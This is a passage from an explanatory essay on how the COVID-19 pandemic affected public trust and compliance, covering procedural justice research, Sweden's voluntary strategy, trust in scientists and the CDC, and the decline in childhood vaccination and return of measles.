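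On 20 November 2025, Baroness Hallett, a retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published her report on the government's decisions. According to the BBC, she concluded that rule-breaking by politicians and their advisers had undermined public confidence and significantly increased the risk that people would not follow the rules. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* quotes her as saying the public is entitled to expect those who make the rules to "abide by them". Cummings, who had declined to respond to the findings before publication, accused the inquiry of cover-ups and of rewriting history.

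Her conclusion about public confidence agrees well with the *Lancet* data. She is more cautious about compliance, concluding only that the risk of rule-breaking increased. That is a reasonable judgement for an inquiry, because a government can't wait for proof before telling its advisers to follow the law, but it doesn't show how many people changed their behaviour.

Rule-breaking also made it harder for governments to communicate. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, reports that Northern Ireland's First Minister, Arlene Foster, refused to appear at press conferences with the deputy First Minister, Michelle O'Neill, after O'Neill attended the funeral of the republican Bobby Storey in June 2020. Their joint briefings stopped for about ten weeks, during which the health minister gave briefings with the chief medical officer and the chief scientific adviser.

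In London, the scientists tried to keep their distance from the scandal. On 25 May 2020, after Cummings defended himself on television, officials pressed Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, to appear at that day's press conference, but both refused. Vallance wrote in his notes that announcing new measures in that setting would "undermine our credibility". The *Lancet* data can't show whether staying away protected them, because respondents rated the health service's ability to cope, not the government's scientific advisers.

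## Does fair procedure win voluntary compliance in an emergency?

Much of the anger at Dominic Cummings was about unfairness. The best-known theory of why people obey rules they dislike, which the American psychologist Tom Tyler has argued for since the 1980s, is that they obey largely because they think the authority treats them fairly. If he is right, a government with only bad news can still earn cooperation by making and enforcing its decisions fairly.

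### From fair treatment to obedience

Suppose a health inspector tells a café owner to close for a month. In Tyler's theory, the owner judges her on four things: whether she listens to his side (voice), whether she applies the same rule to the café next door (neutrality), whether she is polite (respect), and whether she seems to mean well (trustworthy motives). If he judges her well on these, he is more likely to think the health department has the right to decide. He then feels he ought to obey the department even if he thinks this rule is pointless, and stays closed on evenings when no inspector is likely to come.

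Deterrence, unlike fair procedure, depends on the chance and size of a penalty. In 2020 Australian police could fine people $1,600 for breaking lockdown rules. If one breach in a hundred led to a fine, the average fine per breach would have been $16, which would not deter many people from visiting friends. Tyler (2003), in *Procedural Justice, Legitimacy, and the Effective Rule of Law*, accepts that the police can often compel obedience, but this requires continued monitoring.

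The café owner might also stay closed because he believes that opening would endanger his customers. This motive is moral agreement with the rule, and it lasts only as long as he holds that belief. *A Network Approach to Compliance* distinguishes moral agreement from a felt obligation to obey the law because it is the law. That obligation would be especially useful when experts run the emergency response, since it covers rules that people can't assess and the police can't enforce.

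Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 and about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts were legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, such as parking rules, and this belief mattered more than the perceived risk of getting caught. But people have to give up far more to obey a lockdown than to obey parking rules.

### Testing the theory at the roadside

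The first large randomised test of the theory in ordinary policing was in Queensland, Australia. Researchers randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to follow either the usual routine or a script built around Tyler's four elements. Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues report in *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* that the usual stop took about 20 seconds. The scripted stop took about a minute and a half, and officers also told drivers how many people had died on the roads.

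Drivers who heard the script were more satisfied with the police and reported more compliance. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of crime programmes, rates the approach "Promising". But the trial measured compliance by questionnaire, and only about 13 per cent of drivers returned one. It did not record whether anyone drove drunk less often afterwards. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Queensland (Australia) Community Engagement Trial (QCET)* adds that nobody had asked drivers for their views before the stop. Randomisation would normally make up for the lack of earlier views, but with so few replies, the two groups who answered may have differed from the start. The figures on road deaths could also have changed drivers' minds, regardless of how fairly the police treated them.

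MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, repeated the experiment in Scotland and got a different result: drivers' satisfaction and their trust in the officers who stopped them fell slightly compared with the control group, while their general view of the police did not change. The researchers later partly blamed poor implementation, including officers' resentment of how managers had imposed the trial. Drivers were also very satisfied to begin with, which left little room for improvement. Even so, the Scottish result suggests that a script cannot reliably make people feel fairly treated.

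In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep objected that most research on the theory shows only correlation. People who think the police are fair tend to obey the law, but polite, law-abiding people may also get politer treatment, and living in a quiet neighbourhood could improve both a person's dealings with the police and their behaviour. Tyler replied that this was a rush to judgement, because experiments in other settings, such as workplaces, also support a causal effect. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep then reviewed newer studies and still found too little evidence that policies to make policing fairer increase compliance.

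A later trial in three American cities gave Tyler some support. David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned officers who patrolled high-crime streets to receive intensive training in procedural justice or only the standard training. Recorded crime fell by about 14 per cent in the first group's areas relative to the second's, and residents there were less likely to think that the police harassed people. But they were not measurably more likely to see the police as legitimate. Fairer policing may therefore have reduced crime without increasing perceived legitimacy, which is supposed to be the reason it leads people to obey. *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* similarly accepts that police fairness improves young offenders' cooperation and compliance, but finds it unclear whether fairness makes them see the police as more legitimate.

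### Duty to obey during the lockdowns

The pandemic let researchers test the theory on rules that applied to nearly everyone. *Why people comply with COVID-19 social distancing restrictions* (Murphy, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,595 Australians through Facebook about five weeks into the national lockdown. Only about half said they had not socialised with friends or relatives from other households in the past week, and 21 per cent said they had fully followed all five rules the survey covered.

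A sense of duty to support the authorities was by far the best predictor of compliance. In *Policing the COVID-19 pandemic* (Murphy, Sargeant and McCarthy, 2020), people whose sense of duty was one standard deviation higher were 0.39 standard deviations higher in compliance, other things being equal. The figures were 0.08 for thinking the virus was severe and 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for the risk of punishment. An earlier analysis, *Morals, duty or risk?* (Murphy, Williamson and colleagues, 2020), found that fear of a fine did predict compliance, but less strongly than duty and personal morality. Trust in the authorities' competence and good intentions had no clear link with compliance once the researchers controlled for duty.

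Fair policing did little to explain who felt this duty. Its link with duty was only 0.06, compared with −0.37 for opposition to the police's extra powers. Some people may have opposed those powers because they thought the police were unfair, in which case 0.06 is too low. But many others probably objected to the powers themselves, however politely officers used them.

The Australian estimate for duty may be too high, because it leaves out whether people could follow the rules in practice and whether their neighbours did. *Social distancing in America* (Reinders Folmer, Brownlee and colleagues, 2021) included both. The researchers surveyed 2,919 Americans between May and July 2020 and measured how consistently people kept six feet away from others (on a scale from 1 to 7). The table shows how much higher people scored for each extra point of felt duty (on a scale from 1 to 5) as the researchers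 took more factors into account.

| Factors taken into account | Extra distancing per point of duty |
|---|---|
| Background, knowledge, health threat, costs, punishment and moral agreement | 0.11 |
| Also impulsivity, emotions, and trust in science and the media | 0.10 |
| Also whether people they knew kept their distance | 0.09 |
| Also practical ability and opportunity to break the rule | 0.02* |

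*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Even on the first line, someone with the strongest sense of duty would score less than half a point higher than someone with the weakest. Practical ability mattered much more, and moral agreement with distancing came second. Expecting the authorities to enforce the rules fairly made no difference. In Tyler's theory, fairness works through duty, which the researchers had already accounted for, so this last result does not refute him.

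The final estimate for duty may be too low because it adjusts for ability. The questions about ability closely matched those about behaviour, so people who said they kept away from their neighbours would naturally say they were able to. As with fear, the adjustment may also remove part of duty's effect, because a sense of duty can lead someone to shop at quiet times, when it is easier to keep a distance. The sample is also weakened by the loss of about 2,000 people who did not finish the survey or failed its attention checks.

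In some countries, a sense of duty still mattered alongside practical ability. The same Amsterdam-led research group ran surveys in several countries in April 2020, when the rules were strictest. Kooistra and colleagues surveyed 555 people in Britain for *Mitigating COVID-19 in a Nationally Representative UK Sample* (2020) and found that compliance depended mostly on practical ability and felt obligation to obey the law. For *The intelligent lockdown* (2020), Kuiper, de Bruijn and colleagues surveyed 568 people in the Netherlands and found high compliance, which was associated with moral support for the measures and with other people's behaviour. van Rooij, de Bruijn and colleagues surveyed 570 Americans for *Compliance with COVID-19 Mitigation Measures in the United States* (2020) and likewise found that ability, moral support and social norms mattered. The threat of punishment did not predict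 compliance in any of the three countries, and Americans who feared the authorities complied less.

"Duty" may also mean different things in different surveys. American respondents said whether they felt bound to support decisions they disagreed with, which is close to Tyler's idea. In a later Australian survey, *COVID-19 Conspiracies, Trust in Authorities, and Duty to Comply with Social Distancing*, respondents said whether it was everybody's duty to support the authorities by avoiding nine restricted activities. Someone who simply agreed with the restrictions could easily say yes. Stephen Reicher and Clifford Stott, in *On order and disorder during the COVID‐19 pandemic*, argue that people who obey authorities are often "engaged followers" who share the authorities' cause. If so, some of what these surveys record as duty could disappear once people stop believing in the cause.

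People who respected the law in general did not always respect lockdown law. Halliday, Finch and colleagues (2022) asked people in Britain about the two separately in a June 2020 survey, reported in *Why the UK Complied with COVID-19 Lockdown Law*. They found that belief in the legitimacy of law was the main influence on compliance, but that doubts about the lockdown rules weakened it. People judged those rules partly by whether they violated basic rights and whether they worked. *Law and Compliance during COVID-19*, a report from the same project, found that people were more likely to follow a rule if they thought it was law and not just guidance. Expert advice may therefore carry less authority on its own than in a statute.

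### Polite officers and fair decisions

Nearly all this research is about how officials treat people face to face, or how people expect officials to treat them. A fair decision by ministers and their advisers requires other things, such as consulting those affected, giving reasons, sharing the burden equally and offering a way to appeal. Tyler (2015) includes a public say in designing policing policies, but trials of traffic stops cannot measure the effect of that.

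A lockdown in Melbourne shows that a decision can be unfair however courteously the police enforce it. On 4 July 2020 the state government of Victoria confined about 3,000 people to nine public housing towers with immediate effect. Health officials had expected it to start the next day, which would have left some time to arrange food and medicine. The state's ombudsman later found that direct health advice had not called for an immediate start, and that the official who signed the order had about 15 minutes to consider it. Many residents first learned of the lockdown when they saw police outside.

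Emergency rules were hard to appeal against while they were still in force. By the time the English Court of Appeal heard a businessman's challenge to the first lockdown, in the autumn of 2020, the government had repealed the rules he was contesting.

Evidence from courts suggests that good procedure by senior officials may have less effect than courtesy in person. *How do the courts create popular legitimacy?* finds that people's views of a court depend more on whether judges seem trustworthy and concerned about them than on whether the court lets people speak and decides neutrally. Most people never meet a central banker or an epidemiologist, so these experts have few chances to make that impression.

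### Does openness or a say make bad news easier to accept?

In a large set of experiments in Sweden, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) varied both how an authority made a decision and whether participants got the result they wanted. Better procedures made people somewhat more willing to accept decisions, but the result mattered far more. The researchers concluded that governments can achieve little acceptance through procedure alone. Most of the decisions were ordinary, and people may care more about procedure when a rule keeps them at home.

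Openness can reduce compliance while increasing trust. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which more than 13,000 Danes and Americans read different descriptions of a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. A frank account of its drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take it. A health agency that discloses side effects may therefore vaccinate fewer people now, but people may be more likely to believe it later. The experiments did not follow participants long enough to check this.

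The subject of the decision also seems to matter. In another Swedish experiment, Jenny de Fine Licht (2014) found that transparency helped less when decisions traded money against people's lives or health than when they were about less sensitive subjects. Emergency decisions often involve such trade-offs, and publishing the reasoning reveals who is expected to lose.

Giving people a say can make a decision seem fairer even if their comments can't change it. Allan Lind and colleagues (1990) gave students a task and let some of them comment on the target they had to meet. Students who commented before the experimenter set the target thought the procedure was fairest. But those who commented after hearing that the target was final still thought the procedure was fairer than did students who had no say. A government could use this to make people feel better about decisions it has already made.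 David Thacher, in *The limits of procedural justice*, argues that tactics which help police gain compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as evidence that they work.

Real consultation is possible even in a crisis. In the spring of 2020, Niek Mouter and colleagues let about 30,000 Dutch people advise on how to relax the lockdown. Participants chose from eight options after seeing the estimated effects of each, and had to keep the added pressure on hospitals within a limit. They tended to reject options that would have freed only some people, such as those who were already immune or lived in three northern provinces. The exercise took about a week, so lack of time is a weak reason not to consult the public. However, it was not a randomised experiment, and it did not test whether participants followed the rules more closely afterwards.

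## What happened to trust in Sweden, where experts led and most rules were voluntary?

Sweden's government gave experts an unusually large role in its response to COVID-19 and mostly asked people to change their behaviour rather than ordering them to. If compulsion makes people lose trust, trust should have lasted longer in Sweden than elsewhere.

### Why a health agency took the lead

Swedish ministries are small, and separate agencies do most of the government's work. The constitution forbids ministers to tell an agency how to decide a particular case. The cabinet can give agencies general instructions, but its members have to decide on these together. The constitution provides emergency powers for war but not for peacetime civil emergencies.

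The Public Health Agency led Sweden's response. Its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, explained its advice at regular press conferences, usually without politicians beside him, and became the best-known official in the country. The agency's director-general, Johan Carlson, was formally responsible for its decisions.

The law does not fully explain this arrangement. The Corona Commission (2022), an official inquiry, concluded that the government has quite far-reaching control over its agencies and could have taken charge. Until late autumn 2020, ministers accepted the agency's assessments with little scrutiny. A temporary law passed in spring 2020 let them close many kinds of business, but they came to see it as hard to use and did not start work on a better one until August.

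In the spring of 2020 the agency advised people to keep their distance, work from home and avoid unnecessary travel, but nobody could be fined for ignoring this advice. Preschools and schools for younger children stayed open. There were few binding rules at first, as the table shows. The table's spring dates come from the Corona Commission's *Sweden in the pandemic* (2021).

| Date | Measure | Status |
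|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2020 | No more than 500 people at public gatherings | Binding |
| 17 March 2020 | Distance learning for upper secondary schools and universities | Recommended |
| 29 March 2020 | No more than 50 people at public gatherings | Binding |
| 1 April 2020 | No visits to care homes for older people | Binding |
| Late autumn 2020 | No more than eight people at public gatherings, limits on alcohol sales in restaurants | Binding |
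| January 2021 | New law allows wider restrictions | Binding powers |

Sweden also restricted entry in March 2020, under an agreement with other EU states. According to The Local, an English-language news site, it later introduced vaccine passes for indoor events. So "voluntary" describes the first wave much better than the second.

### Did people follow the advice?

Swedes changed their behaviour a good deal without a lockdown. Matz Dahlberg and colleagues compared phone data from early 2020 with the same months of 2019 and found that about a third fewer people were in industrial and commercial areas during the day. Asger Lau Andersen and colleagues compared customers of the same bank in Sweden and in Denmark, where the government had closed much of the economy, and found that spending fell by about 25 per cent in Sweden and 29 per cent in Denmark.

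Some of this change was not compliance. The Corona Commission reports that movement fell rapidly in March 2020, even before the agency asked people to work from home and avoid unnecessary travel. Many people probably moved around less because they were afraid of the virus.

There is better evidence that trust affected which precautions people took. IFN's *The pandemic and its implications on trust* (2022), an account of a research seminar, describes a study in which trust in the government led Swedes to wash their hands more but also to go without masks, which the authorities had hardly recommended. This supports the idea of trust as a shortcut, but it also means that if the agency was wrong about masks, the people who trusted it most were the least protected by them. The Corona Commission later concluded that the agency should have recommended masks indoors and on public transport once there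 were enough of them.

### How trust changed

Trust rose in Sweden much as it did in countries that imposed lockdowns. A University of Gothenburg panel survey measured the same people's trust in Swedish authorities shortly before 11 March 2020 and again in early April. Average trust rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly half a standard deviation. Trust in other people rose by only about 0.01. Most panel members had volunteered for the survey, so the size of the change is less certain than its direction.

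Medical Xpress (2021) reports that confidence in the officials and politicians who commented on the virus soon returned to its earlier level. Bengt Johansson, David Hopmann and Adam Shehata found that the rally in trust in Sweden disappeared as the pandemic came to seem normal.

Trust in the Public Health Agency started higher and fell more slowly. Andersson (2021), in *Myndighetsförtroende under coronapandemin*, reports that 81 per cent of respondents had high trust in the agency in the spring of 2020, 73 per cent that autumn and 65 per cent in the spring of 2021. Net trust fell from plus 75 to plus 50 over the year, which is still high for an institution. Trust in 1177, the health service's advice line, stayed at 72 per cent.

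The agency's losses were concentrated on the political right. The table gives the percentage with high trust in it.

| | Spring 2020 | Spring 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly left-wing | 89 | 82 |
| Clearly right-wing | 74 | 40 |
| Social Democrat supporters | 88 | 81 |
| Sweden Democrat supporters | 57 | 29 |

The Sweden Democrats, a far-right party opposed to the Social Democrat-led government, first joined the consensus behind the voluntary approach, then turned against it as deaths rose, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. They complained that the rules were too weak, whereas similar parties in much of Europe complained that the rules were too strict. Some Swedes may therefore have lost trust in the agency because it asked too little of them, although the survey did not record their reasons.

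Trust in the agency was also closely linked to whether people thought Sweden's strategy had worked. Among those who thought it had succeeded, 92 per cent had high trust in the agency, compared with 25 per cent of those who thought it had failed. This looks more like specific support than lasting attachment, but people who already disliked the agency would also have been more likely to consider its strategy a failure.

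Sweden has unusually good data on trust from before and after the pandemic. The SOM Institute, a survey centre at the University of Gothenburg, has asked about trust in parliament, the government and health care since 1986. These are the percentages of respondents with high trust, from SOM-institutet's *Svenska förtroendetrender 1986–2025* (2026).

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
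|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 37 | 31 | 43 | 40 | 42 | 38 | 40 |
| Government | 39 | 34 | 43 | unclear | unclear | 32 | 37 |
| Health care | 66 | 67 | 78 | 79 | 68 | 70 | 70 |

The published government figures for 2021 match those for 2020 in all five answer categories, and the government figures for 2022 match those for parliament, except that two categories are swapped. Both matches may be copying errors.

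Trust in health care rose sharply, then fell back to about its earlier level. Trust in parliament was still nine points higher in 2025 than in 2019, but it was low in 2019, and the gain since 2018 is only three points. There is no sign in these figures that the pandemic left Swedes with less trust in either institution.

The later figures are harder to interpret because a new right-wing government took office in October 2022. SOM-institutet (2026) found that after the change, people on the left became more negative about Swedish public administration, while people on the right became more positive. The low figure for the government in 2023 refers to different ministers from those who handled the pandemic.

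Opinions of the pandemic response itself had partly recovered by December 2021, when 52 per cent of people were confident in Sweden's handling of the virus and 22 per cent were critical, according to Kantar Public's *Allmänhetens tillit, tankar och beteende under coronapandemin* (2021). Confidence had mostly risen during that year but was still below its September 2020 peak.

### How many people died?

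About 4,000 people in Sweden had died of COVID-19 by the end of May 2020. Relative to population, that was about seven times as many deaths as in Norway, according to *Sweden and the Virus* (Ellingsen and Roine, 2020). The virus had entered many care homes, where some residents died without a doctor assessing them.

Over a longer period, Sweden did much better by European standards. The Corona Commission places it among the countries with the lowest excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 combined. Excess mortality is the number of deaths above the number expected without the pandemic, so it includes deaths that doctors did not attribute to the virus, but it depends heavily on how researchers estimate the expected number.

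Statistics Sweden recorded 98,124 deaths in 2020 and 91,958 in 2021. Sweden had about 12,500 excess deaths over the two years if the baseline is 2019, when unusually few people died (88,766), and a little over 8,000 if the baseline is the 2015 to 2019 average of about 91,000 deaths a year. Neither calculation adjusts for population growth, ageing or the long-term decline in death rates.

The choice of period matters as much. Sweden compares very badly with Norway if the count of excess deaths stops in June 2020. The gap narrows if the count runs to the end of 2022, because Norway had many of its excess deaths that year, and some estimates put Sweden below Norway. But someone who died in 2022 instead of 2020 lived two more years, and the delay gave people time to get vaccinated. Sweden's good cumulative figures therefore don't show that its first wave was unavoidable.

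These later comparisons could not have influenced Swedes' answers to the trust surveys taken in spring 2020 and spring 2021, during the first and third waves.

### What the Corona Commission concluded

The Commission supported the basic strategy. It said that relying on voluntary advice was "fundamentally correct", partly because Swedes kept more personal freedom than people in many other countries. It also approved of keeping schools open for younger children. The health minister, Lena Hallengren, told The Local that she welcomed this verdict.

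In the rest of the report, however, the Commission found that the measures were too few and came too late. It thought the government should have temporarily closed restaurants, shopping centres and other indoor meeting places in mid-March 2020. The agency had assumed that it could protect older people while the virus spread among everyone else, which the Commission described as more of a hope than a plan.

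It also criticised vague advice. Before Easter 2020, officials asked people to think about whether their trip was necessary instead of telling them to stay at home. Voluntary advice needs to be especially clear, because people have no legal text to consult. The advice was also easier to follow for someone who had a car and could work from home than for a bus driver in a crowded flat. Trust in the agency fell somewhat further among people with little education (from 79 to 62 per cent) than among the highly educated (from 88 to 74 per cent), though the difference is too small to prove that this unfairness was the cause.

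The Commission objected most strongly to the government's dependence on a single agency, where one person was ultimately responsible for weighing infections against everything else. It wanted ministers to hear competing scientific opinions and make these choices themselves, since "citizens can call their government, but not a government agency, to account". This criticism would apply even if the agency's advice had been excellent.

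Its case against long lockdowns is weaker. It points out that many countries with repeated lockdowns had worse outcomes than Sweden, but governments often imposed lockdowns because the outbreak was already severe. It also cites violent protests abroad to argue that people are more likely to accept milder measures for a long time. Sweden's trust figures can't test this claim, because nobody knows how Swedes would have reacted to a long lockdown.

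### Do voluntary rules preserve trust?

Swedes already had high trust in their authorities before the pandemic, and as Andersson notes, the strategy relied on that trust. A country where people trust officials can more easily choose voluntary rules, so the fact that Sweden had both doesn't show that voluntary rules protected trust.

The timing doesn't support the idea either. Trust in the Public Health Agency fell by eight points between the spring and autumn of 2020, when most rules were still voluntary. It fell by another eight by the following spring, after the government had introduced more binding rules, but that drop came during a deadly winter, so there is little reason to blame it on compulsion.

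Denmark and Norway are a better test because they are similar to Sweden but chose differently. Denmark adopted strict measures on 11 March 2020, and Norway did so the next day. Danish ministers closed schools even though their health agency had not recommended it. In Norway, the Directorate of Health formally ordered the closures, but the country's inquiry later concluded that the cabinet should have made that decision.

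Experts took the lead in Sweden, and most rules were voluntary. In Norway an expert body issued binding rules, while in Denmark politicians imposed them against their experts' preference. Trust rose in all three countries that spring. In the OECD's first trust survey, mostly carried out in late 2021, about 64 per cent of Norwegians had high or moderately high trust in their national government, the highest share among 22 countries, including Sweden and Denmark. Norway had just changed its government, so part of this may have been goodwill towards new ministers, but two years of binding rules had not destroyed trust there.

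Whether an order is legal may matter more to public trust than whether it is binding. In March 2020 Danes accepted strict limits on their own lives. That November the government imposed a much less restrictive measure on most of them when it ordered farmers to kill all the country's mink because of a mutated virus. It then admitted it had no legal authority to include healthy herds far from any outbreak. The food minister resigned, and confidence in the prime minister dropped in the polls.

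A harder question at the same seminar, IFN reports, was why the other Nordic countries chose strict rules if high trust explains Sweden's mild ones. Part of the answer may be Sweden's constitution and an agency that wanted firm evidence before it acted. High trust gave all these governments the option of relying on advice, so it cannot by itself explain why Sweden chose to.

### Do crises make people want experts in charge?

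Swedes' trust in one agency declined, but they did not necessarily want experts to have less power. *Pandemics meet democracy* (Amat, Arenas and colleagues, 2025) tracked opinion on expert power in Spain through eight online surveys between January 2020 and January 2024. The first took place before the outbreak, and many people responded to more than one.

Support for technocratic government jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation in March 2020, and four years later it was still higher than before the pandemic. Support here means agreeing that experts should decide policy instead of politicians, that politicians should treat problems as technical, and that one would vote for a party that governed well even if one disagreed with its ideas. The share of respondents who considered competence the most important quality in a politician rose by about 7 percentage points, while the share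 who chose honesty fell by about 10.

The sudden jump in the preference for experts between January and March 2020 is hard to explain without the pandemic. Its persistence is harder to interpret, because everyone in Spain lived through the pandemic, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Later political quarrels could have kept the preference high. Amat and colleagues suggest that parties may also have adapted to it and reinforced it. Some people who say experts should decide may simply be fed up with politicians, and might like experts less after a year of being governed by them.

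The study also included an experiment repeated from March 2020 onwards. Researchers asked each person about one randomly chosen threat, either the coronavirus, climate change or international terrorism, and whether stopping it justified drastic measures that might limit individual liberty. At first, far more people agreed for the coronavirus than for the other two threats, but the difference shrank as the danger passed. By January 2024, people were less willing to give up liberties for the coronavirus than for the other threats. Support for uniting around a strong leader followed a similar but weaker pattern. Spaniards seem to have kept their preference for expertise after they stopped accepting emergency restrictions.

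## Did distrust from COVID-19 spread to science and routine childhood vaccination?

Many Americans had less confidence in scientists after the pandemic, while Spaniards wanted experts to have more say. Fewer American children have since had their routine vaccinations, and measles has returned. There is good evidence for parts of one common explanation, which is that anger over lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines turned people against science and then against vaccines in general. But this explanation fits some groups much better than others, and it does not explain why vaccination also fell in other countries.

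### Confidence in scientists

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 87 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence in April 2020, 73 per cent in October 2023 and 77 per cent in October 2025. Among Republicans, including those who lean Republican, the share fell from 85 per cent in April 2020 to 63 per cent in December 2021 and has hardly moved since. Among Democrats, it was never below 86 per cent.

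The share with "a great deal" of confidence changed more.

| | Jan 2019 | Apr 2020 | Nov 2020 | Dec 2021 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 35 | 39 | 39 | 29 | 23 | 28 |
| Republicans | 27 | 27 | 22 | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| Democrats | 43 | 52 | 55 | 43 | 37 | 44 |

Strong confidence fell in both parties between late 2020 and 2023. But Democrats had started from an unusual peak, and by 2025 they were back to their pre-pandemic level, while the share of Republicans with strong confidence had halved.

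These figures cover whoever identified as a Republican in each year, so some of the drop could come from people switching parties. Someone who had lost faith in scientists might have become a Republican for that reason. However, few people change party within 20 months, so switching is unlikely to explain most of the 22-point drop.

The size of the overall loss depends on the starting year. According to SouthGATV's *Whether you trust scientists may depend on your political party, survey says*, 76 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in 2016, about the same as in 2025. The pandemic therefore began when confidence was unusually high. On the same measure for medical scientists, Pew Research Center (2026) reports 84 per cent in 2016, 89 per cent in April 2020 and 79 per cent in 2025. Between 2016 and 2025, the share of people with a great deal of confidence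 in medical scientists rose from 24 to 29 per cent, while the share with little or none rose from 15 to 21 per cent.

*The surprising truth about trust in science* uses a longer series, the General Social Survey. It reports that the share of Americans with at least some confidence in the scientific community stayed above 80 per cent from 1973 to 2024, although the share with a great deal of confidence fell sharply in 2022. It also cites research that treats this fall as part of a wider loss of trust in American institutions, which would make the pandemic a weaker explanation.

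There is little evidence that trust in scientists collapsed worldwide. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people and found that in most countries, most people trusted scientists. The study surveyed each country only once, after the worst of the pandemic, so it can't show whether trust had fallen. The researchers also warn that even a small distrustful minority could affect how governments use scientific evidence. This warning is particularly relevant to vaccination, because measles can spread when only a few children in every hundred are unvaccinated.

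### Two separate losses of trust in the CDC

Republicans lost trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American national health agency, before Democrats did. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, reports that 85 per cent of Americans and 90 per cent of Republicans trusted the CDC on the coronavirus in 2020. KFF later asked about trust in the CDC's vaccine information instead. In September 2023, 88 per cent of Democrats but only 40 per cent of Republicans trusted that information, according to TechTarget.

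Robert F. Kennedy Jr, a prominent vaccine critic, became health secretary in February 2025. By January 2026, trust in the CDC's vaccine information had dropped to 55 per cent among Democrats and was 43 per cent among Republicans. The national figure of 47 per cent therefore reflects both people who lost trust in the agency during the pandemic and people who lost it after the agency's leadership changed.

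*One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found an even faster change. Half of adults trusted the CDC's health recommendations in spring 2026, down from 77 per cent a year earlier. HealthDay's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* (2026) reports that trust fell from 92 to 34 per cent among Democrats but rose from 63 to 67 per cent among Republicans.

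Democrats trusted the CDC more than Republicans did in KFF's poll, but far less than Republicans did in Harvard's. The most likely reason is that KFF asked about vaccines, while Harvard asked about health recommendations in general. Someone who likes the government's new advice to eat less sugar but dislikes vaccines might express trust in the CDC in Harvard's poll but not in KFF's.

Most Democrats still supported vaccination after losing trust in the CDC. In the same Harvard poll, 91 per cent of Democrats supported requiring childhood vaccinations for school, and only 18 per cent wanted fewer vaccines on the recommended schedule. Many probably distrusted the CDC because they thought it had become too sceptical of vaccines. During the pandemic, people who trusted health authorities were somewhat more likely to get vaccinated, but this link depends on what the authorities recommend. A Democratic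 parent in 2026 might ignore the CDC and vaccinate her child on her paediatrician's advice.

### How far childhood vaccination fell

American states require certain vaccinations before children start school, usually at age five, but most let parents claim an exemption on religious or other nonmedical grounds. The CDC's kindergarten figures show how coverage with two doses of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR) changed. In the table, the last column is 100 minus the sum of the other two.

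| School year | MMR coverage (%) | Exempt from at least one vaccine (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 95.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 2020–21 | 93.9 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 2023–24 | 92.7 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 2024–25 | 92.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 2025–26 | 92.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

MMR coverage among US kindergartners has fallen by 2.8 percentage points since the pandemic began and has not recovered. The share of children without documented MMR vaccination rose from about one in 21 to one in 13. KSL's *US kindergarten vaccine coverage falls, CDC says* puts the number of these children at about 280,000.

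The table suggests that coverage fell in two stages. In 2020–21, it dropped while exemptions fell slightly, so parents were not yet refusing in larger numbers. Exemptions account for most of the later decline. The last column is approximate, because a child who is exempt from another vaccine may still have had MMR. Some children without records may also have had their doses.

In 2025–26 exemptions rose by 0.6 percentage points to a record high, but MMR coverage fell by only 0.1 points. Some parents whose children were already missing doses may have filed for an exemption instead of leaving the paperwork unfinished.

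England, which doesn't require vaccination for school, had a similar decline. The share of five-year-olds there with both MMR doses fell from 86.8 per cent in 2019–20 to 83.7 per cent in 2024–25, according to official statistics. It had already fallen by about two percentage points in the five years before the pandemic.

Worldwide, coverage dropped further and then mostly recovered. WHO's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of infants received three doses of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine in 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN warns of cracks in global immunization system* (2026) adds that this was four percentage points higher than in 2021 and one point lower than in 2019. Measles vaccination has recovered less well, with 84 per cent of children getting a first dose and 77 per cent a second.

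### The return of measles

Measles spreads so easily that health agencies aim to vaccinate 95 per cent of people in every community. The Pan American Health Organization, the regional arm of the WHO, withdrew the United States' measles elimination status on 17 November 2026. According to The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026), the same strain had been spreading in the country for at least 12 months. The CDC had confirmed 5,412 cases in 2026 by 12 November, up from 2,289 in all of 2025. At least 10 people had died of measles in 2026, up from three in 2025.

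Lower vaccination makes outbreaks larger, but national coverage hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, so that change can't explain why cases more than doubled. Where the unvaccinated children live and whether the virus reaches them matter more. Suppose all schools are the same size and have 95 per cent coverage, and the national average then falls by 2.8 points. If the whole fall happens in a tenth of the schools, coverage there drops to 67 per cent. An infected traveller who visits one of those schools could start a large outbreak.

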